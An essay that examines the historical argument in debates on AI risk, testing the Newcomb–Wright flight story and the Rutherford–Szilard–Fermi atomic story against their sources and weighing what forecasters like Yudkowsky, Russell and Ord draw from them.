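# Dismissed technologies as an argument about AI risk: flight and atomic energy

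## What are the historical cases meant to show about AI?

People worried about artificial intelligence (AI) use the historical argument to answer critics who find the worry too strange to take seriously. They argue that experts have confidently dismissed technologies that soon arrived, so experts' dismissal of catastrophic risk from AI is weak evidence against it. The usual examples are flying machines and atomic energy.

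People who cite the historical cases are responding to critics' absurdity objection, the view that one can reject a claim such as "AI could destroy humanity" because it sounds outlandish. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind current AI, has called the idea "preposterously ridiculous", as UnHerd reported in 2025. He also has more detailed reasons for his view, which stories about aeroplanes don't answer.

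In October 1903 Simon Newcomb, the best-known American astronomer of his time, argued in print that no one could build a practical flying machine with the materials and engines then available. Wilbur and Orville Wright flew their airplane that December.

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, called hopes of getting power from atoms "moonshine". By the usual account, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction within about a day. In a chain reaction, each nuclear reaction releases neutrons that cause at least one more. Enrico Fermi still thought a chain reaction was unlikely in 1939, but he had the first one running in Chicago by the end of 1942.

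People told both stories long before anyone applied them to AI. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected expert predictions that had gone wrong, including Newcomb's, which he quoted, and sorted the mistakes by type. He classed Newcomb's as a failure of nerve, in which a forecaster has all the necessary facts but won't follow them to their conclusion. He classed Rutherford's as a failure of imagination, in which the decisive fact is still undiscovered and the forecaster doesn't allow for it. A forecaster can guard against a failure of nerve by rechecking the calculations, but that would not have shown Rutherford a reaction nobody had found yet.

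Clarke summed this up in a law: a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says it is impossible. People still cite the law in arguments about AI. Slate Star Codex's review of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, opens with it, only half-jokingly.

Richard Rhodes is a common source for the atomic story, as Clarke is for Newcomb's. His history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) begins with Szilard waiting to cross a London street, and it includes the 1939 conversation in which Fermi put his "remote possibility" of a chain reaction at ten per cent. Russell takes the date of Szilard's idea from the book, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord takes the Fermi conversation from it. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, an online reply to Ord and others, points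 out that several authors making similar points used the same handful of cases, probably because they had read each other or a common source. Finding Rutherford's "moonshine" remark in four books about AI therefore gives a reader no more evidence than finding it in one.

### The fire alarm essay

The 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* makes the fullest use of the cases. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of very capable AI since 2001. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Yudkowsky argues that no event will show people that it is time to start working on AGI safety. He was writing against people who thought AGI was so distant that nobody could do useful safety work on it yet, and who, he observes,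 must be waiting for such an event.

"There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" takes its title from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time. Of eight groups of three, five did nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10 per cent of the time. On Yudkowsky's reading, each person looks to the others for signs of alarm while hiding their own. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets people leave without looking silly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He thinks progress in AI will keep producing signs that people can dispute, but never a shared signal like a fire alarm.

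Yudkowsky supports this claim with historical cases. In 1901, he writes, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. (The source is a 1908 speech in which Wilbur recalled the remark.) In 1939 Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky adds, admitting that he had lost the reference, that in 1940 Fermi still thought net power from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei, was fifty years away if it was possible at all.

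He concedes that "fifty years" is sometimes right, since people also said that flight was decades away when it was. He objects that people make the same forecast whether success is fifty years away or two, because the forecast reflects a state of mind, roughly "I don't see how to do this", that feels the same in both cases.

A little probability makes the point exact. Write the odds that a technology is far off rather than near as P(far)/P(near). After an expert says "fifty years", the new odds are

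P(far)/P(near) × P(says "fifty years" | far)/P(says "fifty years" | near).

To use invented numbers, if experts say "fifty years" nine times in ten when a technology is far off, and also nine times in ten when it is near, the ratio of the two rates is 1 and the forecast is no evidence either way. If they say it nine times in ten when the technology is far off but only three times in ten when it is near, the forecast triples the odds that it is far off. The forecast's value therefore depends heavily on how often people close to success say "fifty years". Wilbur Wright and Fermi show that this happens, but two cases are too few to show how often.

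Yudkowsky next argues that a technology arrives when the best-informed people in the world can build it, and that the date has little to do with what the average researcher knows. A typical scientist in the field who says she can't see how anyone would build AGI is describing her own knowledge, which may be some way behind the most advanced work. Three months before his reactor ran, Fermi no longer thought it impossible or distant, because by then he knew everything known within the project. A good physicist outside the project could have kept saying "fifty years" while the reactor was running in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Yudkowsky argues that if even the Wrights and Fermi couldn't see success coming a few years ahead, people further from the work have even less chance of seeing it.

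Yudkowsky uses Rutherford as an example of someone who judged a technology by the tools of his day. In 1933 physicists split atoms by bombarding them with other particles, which was slow, laborious work. Yudkowsky suggests they may have felt that people who talked of atomic power had no idea how hard it was to split atoms. This is a guess about psychology, and Rutherford also had a physical reason. UnHerd recounts that he had noted that firing enough protons to hit one nucleus took far more energy than the hit released, which was true of the method he had. Yudkowsky hears the same complaint from AI researchers who stress how much work their present results take. He thinks this has very little bearing on when advances will come, because the tools keep changing. He had asked on Twitter how many years back one must go before one graduate student could now reproduce in a week everything the field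 could then do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years.

Yudkowsky also cites a conference panel where well-known AI researchers had agreed, except for two who stayed silent, that AGI was very far off. He asked the panel for the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody would manage within two years. After a silence he got two answers, in a much more tentative tone. He concluded that the panel's confidence about the coming decades hadn't come from any model of progress. The anecdote isn't about flight or atomic energy, but the historical argument depends on evidence like it, because Wilbur Wright's bad forecast only counts against modern forecasters who have equally little basis for their predictions.

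Yudkowsky uses the historical cases almost entirely to make a point about timing. He doesn't argue that AGI must be possible because flight was. He never names Newcomb, and mentions only some "esteemed intellectuals" who still thought flight impossible four years after the Wrights had flown, to show how slowly the news travelled. Leaving Newcomb out suits his purpose, because readers could easily put an outside astronomer's mistake down to ignorance, but not a mistake by the man who built the aeroplane.

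### Four conclusions from the same stories

Other writers tell these stories and take different things from them. There are at least four claims in circulation, and a reader can accept some and reject others:

1. An expert's dismissal doesn't show that a technology is impossible.
2. A technology may arrive without any warning that people agree on.
3. Present difficulty is a poor guide to future difficulty.
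4. People should prepare before they are sure.

The most modest and most widely shared of these claims is that dismissing a technology doesn't show it is impossible. Russell (2014) used the atomic story to make this point in *Of myths and moonshine*. He was answering *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier described fear of intelligent machines as a religious myth expressed in technical terms. Russell set Rutherford's speech beside Szilard's idea and concluded that the insight that proves an authority wrong may sometimes come within hours of his calling something impossible. He wrote that none of this proves AI will end the world, and that no proof is necessary, only a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility". He made that argument separately, using the atomic story to get it a hearing. He argued that a machine that pursues a badly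 specified objective very competently will sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out.

The Rutherford story is a fair reply to Lanier's claim that the danger is speculative, but it doesn't answer his main complaint, which was that talking about AI as a being distracts people from the machinery that would do the killing, such as cheap armed drones. Someone could agree with that complaint and still expect AGI next year.

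In *Human Compatible*, Russell applied the Rutherford story to his own profession. As Slate Star Codex quotes him, he was surprised that a major report by AI researchers declared superhuman robots probably not even possible, without any argument or evidence. He suspected tribalism, and replied that nobody can insure against catastrophe "simply by betting against human ingenuity". The physicist Max Tegmark used Rutherford similarly in *Life 3.0* (2017), to argue that no one can be confident the chance of superhuman AI this century is zero. Tegmark also cited the fusion power plants and flying cars that never came, so his argument also counts against confident optimists.

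Ord gives the shortest version of the argument in *The Precipice* (2020), covering Rutherford, Fermi, the sceptics of flight and Wilbur Wright in a few sentences. He concludes that confident denials by eminent scientists are a reason to be sceptical of a technology, "but not to bet our lives against ...". He therefore still gives the experts' judgment some weight, which Clarke's law hardly does. He also acknowledges that many technologies have come late or not at all.

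Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, make a much stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide forecasts into easy and hard calls, and say it is a relatively easy call that someone will eventually build a thing that the laws of physics allow. They cite flight, nuclear weapons and Moon rockets as cases that people predicted for the right reasons. They therefore emphasize the forecasters who were right, while Russell and Ord emphasize the experts who were wrong. If experts' denials are merely weak evidence, it remains an open question whether a technology will be built, but the claim that someone will build whatever physics permits comes close to settling it. To support that claim, one would want to know how many physically possible machines nobody ever built.

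The book's online supplement, *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, comes closest to answering the absurdity objection directly. Fermi's first response to the idea of a chain reaction was "Nuts!", and it took questioning to get him to call it a remote possibility and then to put the chance at ten per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what physical argument supported his first response. They suspect there wasn't one, and that the idea felt crazy because its consequences would be so large. They point out that no law of nature rules out events with large consequences.

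Yudkowsky's 2017 essay makes the strongest claim about lack of warning. He put a significant share of his probability on a future in which outsiders see little until something like Hiroshima. Ord draws the weaker conclusion that new technologies can be upon us very quickly. The 2025 book uses timing as its standard example of a hard prediction and says people err in both directions, predicting two years when the truth is fifty and fifty when it is two. It gives Wilbur Wright's fifty years as "a thousand years". Russell's "hours" can mislead here because they cover only the time between Rutherford's speech and Szilard's idea. A working reactor took another nine years. A reader of the physics journals would have had some warning during those years, at least until the physicists stopped publishing.

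Yudkowsky argues at length that present difficulty is a poor guide to what will later be possible, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's experience is a good example. In his blog post on the 2025 book, Aaronson recalls that around 2008 he and most of his colleagues found Yudkowsky's worries "comically premature" because AI was then so primitive. He has since changed his mind, and calls what neural networks can now do the greatest scientific surprise of his lifetime.

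All of these writers want people to prepare before they are sure, but for different reasons. Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that when to start depends on how long the work takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he writes, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. The essay in UnHerd is about fear. Its author imagines an educated person in the early 1930s who hears the chemist Frederick Soddy say that atoms could power cities or blow them up, hears Rutherford say otherwise, and can't judge between them. The author thinks such a person should have been uncertain and a bit scared.

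In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord gives a 50 per cent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and an 80 per cent chance that humanity stays in charge of its future if they do. He multiplies the 50 per cent by the remaining 20 per cent to get a 10 per cent chance of losing control. The historical cases can help with the 50 per cent estimate by discouraging anyone from setting it at zero. They have no bearing on the 20 per cent, because that is a claim about harm and the cases are about whether a machine would work.

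The Fermi story also involves a ten per cent chance, which the physicist Isidor Rabi told Fermi isn't remote "if it means that we may die of it". Yudkowsky and Soares say that a small enough chance isn't worth thinking about, even when death is at stake. They admire Fermi for agreeing to change his behaviour before the technology existed, while he was still a sceptic. He had wanted Szilard to publish the idea, where German physicists could read it, but he agreed to keep it secret.

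Fermi at least had a definite thing to do, which was to keep quiet. Aaronson says that in 2008 he would ask Yudkowsky's circle what exactly they wanted him to do if they were right, and he still thinks it was a fair question. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay offers an answer of sorts, which is that anyone who plans to work on the problem later should spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they can for making AGI safe, and publish it, however bad it is.

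## What did Newcomb and the Wright brothers say about flight?

People who cite Newcomb usually quote a single scornful sentence. He published a long argument against flying machines, and most of the physics in it is correct. His essay "The Outlook for the Flying-Machine" came out in the weekly *Independent* on 22 October 1903, two weeks after a machine built by another astronomer, Samuel Langley, had dropped into the Potomac on launch. Newcomb reprinted it in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields of Popular Science* (1906), mixed with passages from his 1901 magazine article *Is the Airship Coming?*

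### Newcomb's argument

Newcomb began by comparing a flying machine with a bird. Unlike a bird, the machine has no brain or nerves of its own, so it needs a man to guide it, and he adds about 150 pounds of dead weight. Newcomb thought this problem might be insurmountable.

Newcomb also saw no way to land. Only speed holds an aeroplane up, and he pictured a pilot travelling at several hundred feet per second who would begin to fall as soon as he slowed down. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints the 1903 text of this passage. Newcomb added that a steamship with a broken engine floats until the crew repair it, but that a flying machine with a broken engine would kill everyone aboard.

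Newcomb relied most on the square-cube law. If a builder enlarges an object without changing its shape, its weight grows with the cube of its length and its surface area with the square. If every dimension of a flying machine is doubled, it weighs eight times as much (2³) but has only four times the wing surface (2²), so it has half as much lifting surface per unit of weight.

Newcomb imagined a machine small enough to fit in a watch-case, able to fly around a room carrying a button. A copy twice the size, he wrote, might carry two or three buttons but never more than four. To see why, measure everything in buttons. If the small machine weighs w and can just carry one button, its wings can hold up w + 1. At n times the size, it can carry

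load = (w + 1)n² − wn³.

Suppose the small machine weighs half a button:

| Size | Weight of machine | Weight the wings can hold up | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 0 |

In 1901 Newcomb argued that nobody would get a man into the air by building a bigger flying machine, because enlarging it adds weight faster than lift. In his example, the machine doubled in size carries two buttons, and the one tripled in size can only just lift itself. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be the work of a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. This was already out of date, since Langley had flown a large steam-driven model twice on 6 May 1896, as the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have* recounts.

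### Where the argument fails

As boys, the Wrights had run into the same law. In a 1908 article for The Century, they recalled building larger and larger copies of a toy helicopter and finding, to their astonishment, that the larger ones flew less. This didn't discourage them permanently. American Heritage quotes Orville's later recollection that they couldn't see anything in a bird's flight "that could not be built on a larger scale and used by man".

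The law applies only to machines of the same design, and Newcomb knew this. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that one could evade the law by changing the design in a way that amounted to adding more small machines. Newcomb replied that this was "quite true", and that he had meant only machines "on the same model throughout". He joked that enough humming-birds could carry a party of people, and asked how anyone would combine their forces, but left the question open. Yet he ended the 1906 version with a conclusion about every design, which the law can't support. He declared that "no possible combination of known substances", mechanisms and sources of power would ever carry men long distances through the air, and he considered this as completely demonstrated as any physical fact could be.

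Newcomb missed that a light wing could get its stiffness from the arrangement of its parts. In 1901 he described the metal he would need as a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and weighing no more than a ton, or about half a pound per square foot. The glider that the Wrights flew that summer, weeks before his article appeared, carried a man and weighed 98 pounds with 290 square feet of wing, or about a third of a pound per square foot. The Wrights made it stiff by setting two cloth-covered wings one above the other and bracing them with struts and wires, adapting a truss that Octave Chanute, a railway engineer, had used in a glider in 1896.

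Newcomb was also behind on engines. He discussed steam and electricity, while Wilbur was counting on the car industry to produce light petrol engines. The brothers planned a machine of 600 pounds, including the pilot, with eight horsepower. Their engine was stronger than they expected, so they added 150 pounds of strengthening, as much as Newcomb's pilot weighed, which brought the total to 750 pounds. The usual figures for the finished 1903 Flyer are about 510 square feet of wing and 12 horsepower. Each square foot of wing therefore held up about a pound and a half, and each horsepower moved about 62 pounds.

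That was not much power, even by the standards of the day. In 1894 the inventor Hiram Maxim had tested a four-ton biplane with 360 horsepower of steam, or one horsepower for every 22 pounds. It rose a few inches, broke its guard rails and crashed. So a known kind of engine had supplied enough power nine years before Newcomb wrote. Maxim had no way to control the machine in the air, and Newcomb, who discussed Maxim's experiment, wrote almost nothing about balance.

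A larger machine can also get around the square-cube law by flying faster. Lift grows with wing area and with the square of speed, so a machine twice as long, wide and tall can lift eight times as much if it flies about 1.4 times as fast. Flying faster takes more power per pound, so a better engine helps.

Newcomb's landing problem arose partly because he imagined a flat wing ten feet square, which would have to move very fast to carry a man. With about five times that wing area, the Wrights flew slowly. Their longest flight on 17 December 1903 covered 852 feet of ground in 59 seconds against a 20-mile-an-hour wind, so the plane's speed was roughly 30 miles an hour through the air and 10 over the sand. A pilot whose engine stops can also glide down. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal began gliding and landing without an engine in 1891. Newcomb never mentions him or any other glider pilot.

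Clarke's label for Newcomb, a "failure of nerve", is therefore only partly right. Newcomb didn't draw the conclusion that followed from his concession to Bell, but he also left out the most useful facts available.

### New forces and old wonders

Newcomb qualified his doubts about flight. In the 1903 text, quoted in Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes*, he thought it "quite likely" that in the twentieth century natural forces would carry people between continents faster than a bird. In the 1906 reprint he weakened this to "not impossible". He thought it would take "a great discovery, not a great invention", such as a substance a hundred times as strong as steel or a way to reverse gravity.

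Newcomb did not rule out flight for ever, but the Wrights needed none of the discoveries he thought it required. They made their first glider from ordinary materials such as ash ribs, steel wire and sateen. They did discover that the standard tables of air pressure were wrong, and a defender of Newcomb could point to that. But they did it with a fan, a wooden box, bicycle spokes and hacksaw blades, and the result was better numbers for a force that was already known. Their work was the "mere ingenious contrivance" that Newcomb had expected to keep failing.

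Strictly, Newcomb had denied that men could fly *long distances*, and 852 feet isn't long. But by 1905 the Wrights had flown more than six miles in a single flight, and in June 1906 Newcomb still republished his essay, in a book whose preface said he had tried to bring the material up to date. Many others were also skeptical. In *They Wouldn't Believe* (1955), Fred Kelly, the Wrights' authorized biographer, blamed the press's neglect of the flights on disbelief and rejected the excuse that the brothers had been secretive.

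The line most often attributed to Newcomb, that flight by heavier-than-air machines is "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", has no known primary source. Today in Science History lists it under 1902, notes that people always quote it without a reference, and asks readers to send one. The line is close to his real opinions, since he wrote in 1901 that even with a new metal or a new force, a flying machine could do no more than carry its owner. The sentence about known substances is a safer quotation because he did write it.

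Newcomb also expected critics to hold up "as a warning example" the philosophers who had declared things impossible that later happened. He thought the popular reply, "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible", was unsound when applied to "a wonder long sought and never found". Mathematicians had tried for thousands of years to square the circle before proving it impossible. He also observed that a person in 1800 imagining the coming century would probably have named the flying machine, and would have missed the railway, the telegraph and the telephone.

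This point is reasonable, and it bears on selection bias, discussed later, but Newcomb applied it badly. Nobody had a proof against flight like the proof that the circle can't be squared, and birds fly. He also treated centuries of wishing to fly as centuries of competent work. Wilbur Wright took the same record of failure as a sign that the field was neglected. In September 1900 he wrote to his father that flight was almost the only great problem that a multitude of investigators had *not* pursued, so he could expect to get further than anyone before him.

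### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

Wilbur Wright recalled his fifty-year forecast in a speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, when he accepted a gold medal from the Aéro Club de France. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* quotes him as adding that the shock of being so wrong had made him avoid predictions ever since.

Accounts differ on how long Wilbur thought human flight would take. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, he predicted that men would fly, but not within "our lifetime", while Orville remembered him saying "Not within a thousand years would man ever fly." Wilbur was 34 and Orville about 30, so "our lifetime" is roughly consistent with the version that says fifty years. A thousand years sounds more like exasperation than an estimate. Both brothers were recalling a private conversation, which Orville placed on the journey home from Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, in August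 1901.

They were gloomy because their glider, the largest anyone had tried to fly, had fallen far short of their expectations. They had expected it, flown as a kite, to lift a man in winds of fifteen to twenty miles an hour. To calculate lift, they had multiplied together the wing area, the square of the wind speed, a figure from Lilienthal's tables, and a standard coefficient, 0.005, which engineers had trusted for nearly 150 years. The brothers later worked out that the coefficient should be about 0.0033. That error alone would leave a wing with a third less lift than its designer expected.

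The glider also turned the wrong way when Wilbur twisted the wings to steer, starting into the turn and then reversing. On the day he got home in 1901, Wilbur wrote to Octave Chanute about a result that "completely upsets our theories" about turning. Ten years later, in a remark that Flying magazine quotes, he recalled that the brothers had doubted they would ever resume their experiments. Although they had fallen short of their own calculations, Chanute, who had watched some of the trials, assured them that they had done better than any of their predecessors.

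Wilbur soon sounded more hopeful in public. On 18 September, less than a month after the journey home, he gave a talk to engineers in Chicago, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*. He told them that balancing and steering were the remaining obstacle, that all other difficulties were minor, and that once someone had solved this problem "the age of flying machines will have arrived". This was too optimistic, since the brothers still had to make new measurements of wing pressures and spend months on a theory of propellers. He gave no date, but nobody in the audience would have guessed that he thought flight was fifty years away.

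The talk complicates Yudkowsky's use of the remark in his fire alarm essay. The story supports his view that "fifty years" can express frustration more than knowledge, because the remark followed a bad few weeks and the hopeful talk came soon afterwards. It gives less support to the idea that the people closest to the work couldn't see success coming, because when Wilbur had to explain his reasons to engineers, he said that one large problem stood in the way.

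### How near flight looked in 1903

The *New York Times* made the most extravagant forecast. On 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's machine fell into the river, the paper predicted in an editorial called "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly" that mathematicians and mechanics would need "one million to ten million years" to achieve flight. Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* notes that this figure came from a comparison with evolution. The writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to become a good flier, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. The writer then apparently multiplied both figures by a thousand because machines are passive matter and can't adapt as living things do.

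This was mockery that included some arithmetic, and it is weak evidence of expert opinion. On the same day, Orville wrote in his diary that he and Wilbur had started assembling their machine, which they flew 69 days later.

A careful reader could have judged the prospects of flight much better than the editorial did. Lilienthal had flown sixteen gliders, with some glides reaching 750 feet or more, and Langley's model had shown that a large powered machine could fly without a pilot. Chanute had published a book in 1894 that collected earlier experimenters' results. These results were easy to find. When Wilbur asked the Smithsonian Institution for information in May 1899, an official sent four pamphlets and a reading list within days, and Langley's book on aerodynamics cost him a dollar.

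The same reader would also have found discouraging news. Lilienthal died after a crash in 1896, and the British glider pilot Percy Pilcher also died experimenting. Maxim gave up after spending $100,000. Langley believed that he only had to enlarge his successful model to carry a man, a step that Newcomb's law gives reason to doubt. His full-sized machine failed again on 8 December 1903. The Wrights recalled that by 1900 the public classed believers in flight with the inventors of perpetual motion.

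Scientists and engineers were more divided than the public. Langley was among the best-regarded astronomers in the United States, and the government had granted him $25,000 to build his machine, with the prospect of another $25,000. Bell and Chanute were also hopeful. In 1903 Newcomb was one eminent man in a dispute with several others. Within a few years, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* was using him as its example of a mistaken authority, which is how most people now first hear of him.

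## What did Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi say about atomic energy?

Newcomb published his argument himself, but Rutherford's "moonshine" remark comes from reports of a talk he gave in Leicester on 11 September 1933, at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The reports differ. In the best-known version, which Today in Science History's *Moonshine Quotes* credits to The Times, he said that anyone hoping to get power by transforming atoms "is talking moonshine". *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, quotes the same day's Times with different wording. In that version, Rutherford first says that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way".

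Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote the version most favourable to Rutherford, in which he speaks only of "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge". In that wording he made no forecast. Nature's account, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), has "merest moonshine" without this limit, but the phrase comes at the end of a passage about firing streams of particles at nuclei. Newspaper readers further away got less context from a cable in the Otago Daily Times, *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), which said only that experiments had proved the hopes of atomic energy to be moonshine.

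Rutherford was probably talking about bombardment, the method he and his colleagues had come to Leicester to discuss, and he was right about it.

### Why bombardment could not pay

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Newspapers promised an end to "irksome manual labour", and Badash and colleagues think Rutherford probably made the moonshine remark because such stories irritated him.

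Splitting one lithium nucleus releases about 17 million electronvolts. By 1933 Cockcroft and Walton could accelerate protons to 0.7 million electronvolts, so a single hit released about 25 times the energy of the proton that caused it, which is why the newspapers were excited. But one proton in 25 would have had to hit a nucleus to match the energy put into the beam, and only a tiny fraction did. The rest lost their energy in the target. Backreaction compares the scheme to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

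James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in the same laboratory in 1932. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. This alone didn't solve the problem, because physicists made neutrons by bombarding other nuclei, which wasted energy in the same way.

In a chain reaction, the reaction supplies its own neutrons. Let k be the average number of new reactions that each reaction causes. One neutron from outside that causes a first reaction then leads to

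1 + k + k² + k³ + …

reactions in all. If k is 0.5, the total is 2, which hardly helps. If k is 1 or more, the sum grows until something stops it. At k = 2 the eightieth step alone contains about 10²⁴ reactions, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Rutherford's calculation is the case k = 0, and in 1933 nobody had found a nuclear reaction with any other value. Europhysics News (2011) makes the same point more briefly: his remark is true of a single reaction, and a chain reaction changes the situation.

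He can't have dismissed fission, since nobody knew of it until more than five years later.

### Did Rutherford mean it?

Rutherford had imagined atomic power early, although Clarke called his later dismissal of it a failure of imagination. In his 1904 textbook, Rutherford wrote that if anyone could control how fast radioactive elements decay, a small quantity of matter would yield an enormous amount of energy. In 1914 he said this did "not at present seem at all promising". Two years later, with Europe at war, he hoped that nobody would manage it until people had learned to live in peace.

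In a 2011 article that Backreaction quotes, the historian John Jenkin uses this kind of evidence to argue that Rutherford knew neutrons might open a way to nuclear energy, and that his later denials were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a terrible weapon. If so, the moonshine remark wasn't a mistake, but it would still be a reason to distrust experts' public dismissals, since experts may hide what they fear.

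Nature's report of the talk gives this some support, since it predicts that the neutron will prove "a very powerful weapon of research". But that prediction is about research rather than power stations, and other evidence points to ordinary scepticism. Cockcroft, who knew Rutherford well, recalled in *The Early Days of the Canadian and British Atomic Energy Projects* that Rutherford had doubted throughout his Cambridge years that anyone could release the energy. Rutherford also told an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, not to worry about atoms disintegrating, because if it were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". The letter was private, so he had no public to mislead, but he wrote it years before the discovery of the neutron, so it can't settle what he thought in 1933. Jenkin may be right, but it seems more likely that Rutherford meant what he said.

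Specialists disagreed about atomic energy. Francis Aston, who worked in the same laboratory as Rutherford, told the British Association in 1922 that releasing it might become humanity's greatest achievement. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* lists Niels Bohr, Albert Einstein and Isidor Rabi among the physicists who shared Rutherford's doubts.

### Szilard's five years without a material

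*Moonshine*, the opening chapter of Rhodes's history, says Szilard thought of the chain reaction while crossing a London street on Tuesday 12 September 1933, the day after the speech. In *England 1933*, a typescript of his recollections, Szilard says only that the idea came to him in "the Fall of 1933" while he was pondering Rutherford's statement. The typescript also misdates *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about atomic bombs, to 1933. Szilard's memory for dates was evidently imperfect, so the one-day gap is plausible but not certain.

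Szilard read about Rutherford's lecture in the newspapers, according to *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* by Herbert Anderson, who later worked with both men. Scientific American's *Leo Szilárd, a traffic light and a slice of nuclear history* instead has him coming straight from the lecture.

Szilard realized in the street that he needed an element that would absorb one neutron, split, and emit two. In a passage that The New York Review of Books quotes, he admits that he didn't yet see "how one would go about finding such an element". He applied for a patent in the spring of 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. His first candidate was beryllium, which physicists then wrongly believed to be unstable.

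Leading British physicists told Szilard that his chain reaction wouldn't work. Weart notes in *Scientists with a secret* that they were correct about the mechanisms he was then proposing. Popular accounts rarely mention this. Experts dismissed Szilard's specific proposals for several years, and they were right each time.

Szilard wrote in 1935 that action would seem "premature" to many people until it was too late to act. This is very close to the thesis of Yudkowsky's 2017 fire alarm essay.

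Szilard kept looking for a chain reaction, and in 1938 he spent two weeks in Rochester, New York, testing indium, which had behaved as if neutrons might be splitting it. He found that they weren't. "At that point I abandoned the idea of a chain reaction," he recalled in his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, because he couldn't make the process work. Anderson dates the discovery of fission, by the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, to 22 December.

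This letter is better evidence than Wilbur Wright's remark about fifty years for the claim that the people closest to a technology can't see it coming. The letter has a date and an addressee, while the two brothers remembered the remark differently. The letter also shows how little a good idea can do without the right material. Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions for longer than anyone else alive, and he gave up just before the last piece he needed was found.

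Once physicists knew about fission, the idea of a neutron chain reaction was fairly obvious. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Ord counts only two people who thought of it in the six years before the discovery of fission was announced, Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau. After the announcement, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week of one another. So discovering fission was the step that held everyone up, though Szilard's insight gets most of the attention. Fermi's own team had been splitting uranium in Rome since 1934 without realising it, because the aluminium foil they used to block the uranium's natural radiation also stopped the fragments that would have revealed fission.

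| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 September 1933 | Rutherford's speech |
| Autumn 1933, perhaps 12 September | Szilard thinks of the chain reaction |
| Spring 1934 | Szilard applies for a patent |
| 21 December 1938 | Szilard writes to withdraw the patent |
| Late December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann discover fission |
| 26 January 1939 | Szilard reinstates the patent |
| 3 March 1939 | Szilard and Walter Zinn detect neutrons from fission |
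| 2 December 1942 | Fermi's reactor runs in Chicago |

A working reactor came just under four years after the discovery of fission. That is still fast, and it is a fairer measure of how quickly the technology arrived than Russell's "hours".

### What Fermi's ten per cent covered

Szilard heard about fission in January 1939 from his friend Eugene Wigner, a physicist at Princeton. He saw at once that the fragments of a split uranium nucleus would have too many neutrons for their charge, and concluded that they must emit some. These neutrons could then split more nuclei. He wanted to warn Fermi, who had just moved to Columbia University, but a fever kept him in bed for a week or more.

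By the time Szilard recovered, Fermi had thought of it too. At a conference in Washington on 26 January, Fermi told other physicists that fission might release neutrons, for the same reason Szilard had given. So Fermi already knew the idea when he called it "Nuts!", although later versions of the story suggest he was hearing it for the first time.

Szilard had asked Rabi to tell Fermi that secondary neutrons were very likely, that they might make a chain reaction possible, that this might lead to bombs, and that physicists should therefore keep the subject secret. Fermi answered the whole message with "Nuts!" He disliked secrecy on principle, so some of his scorn may have been for the request to keep the subject secret.

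Rabi and Szilard then went to Fermi's office to ask what he meant. Fermi said there was "the remote possibility that neutrons may be emitted in the fission of uranium", which could make a chain reaction possible. Rabi asked how remote. "Well, 10 per cent," said Fermi. Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it, and that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him those odds of dying, he would get excited.

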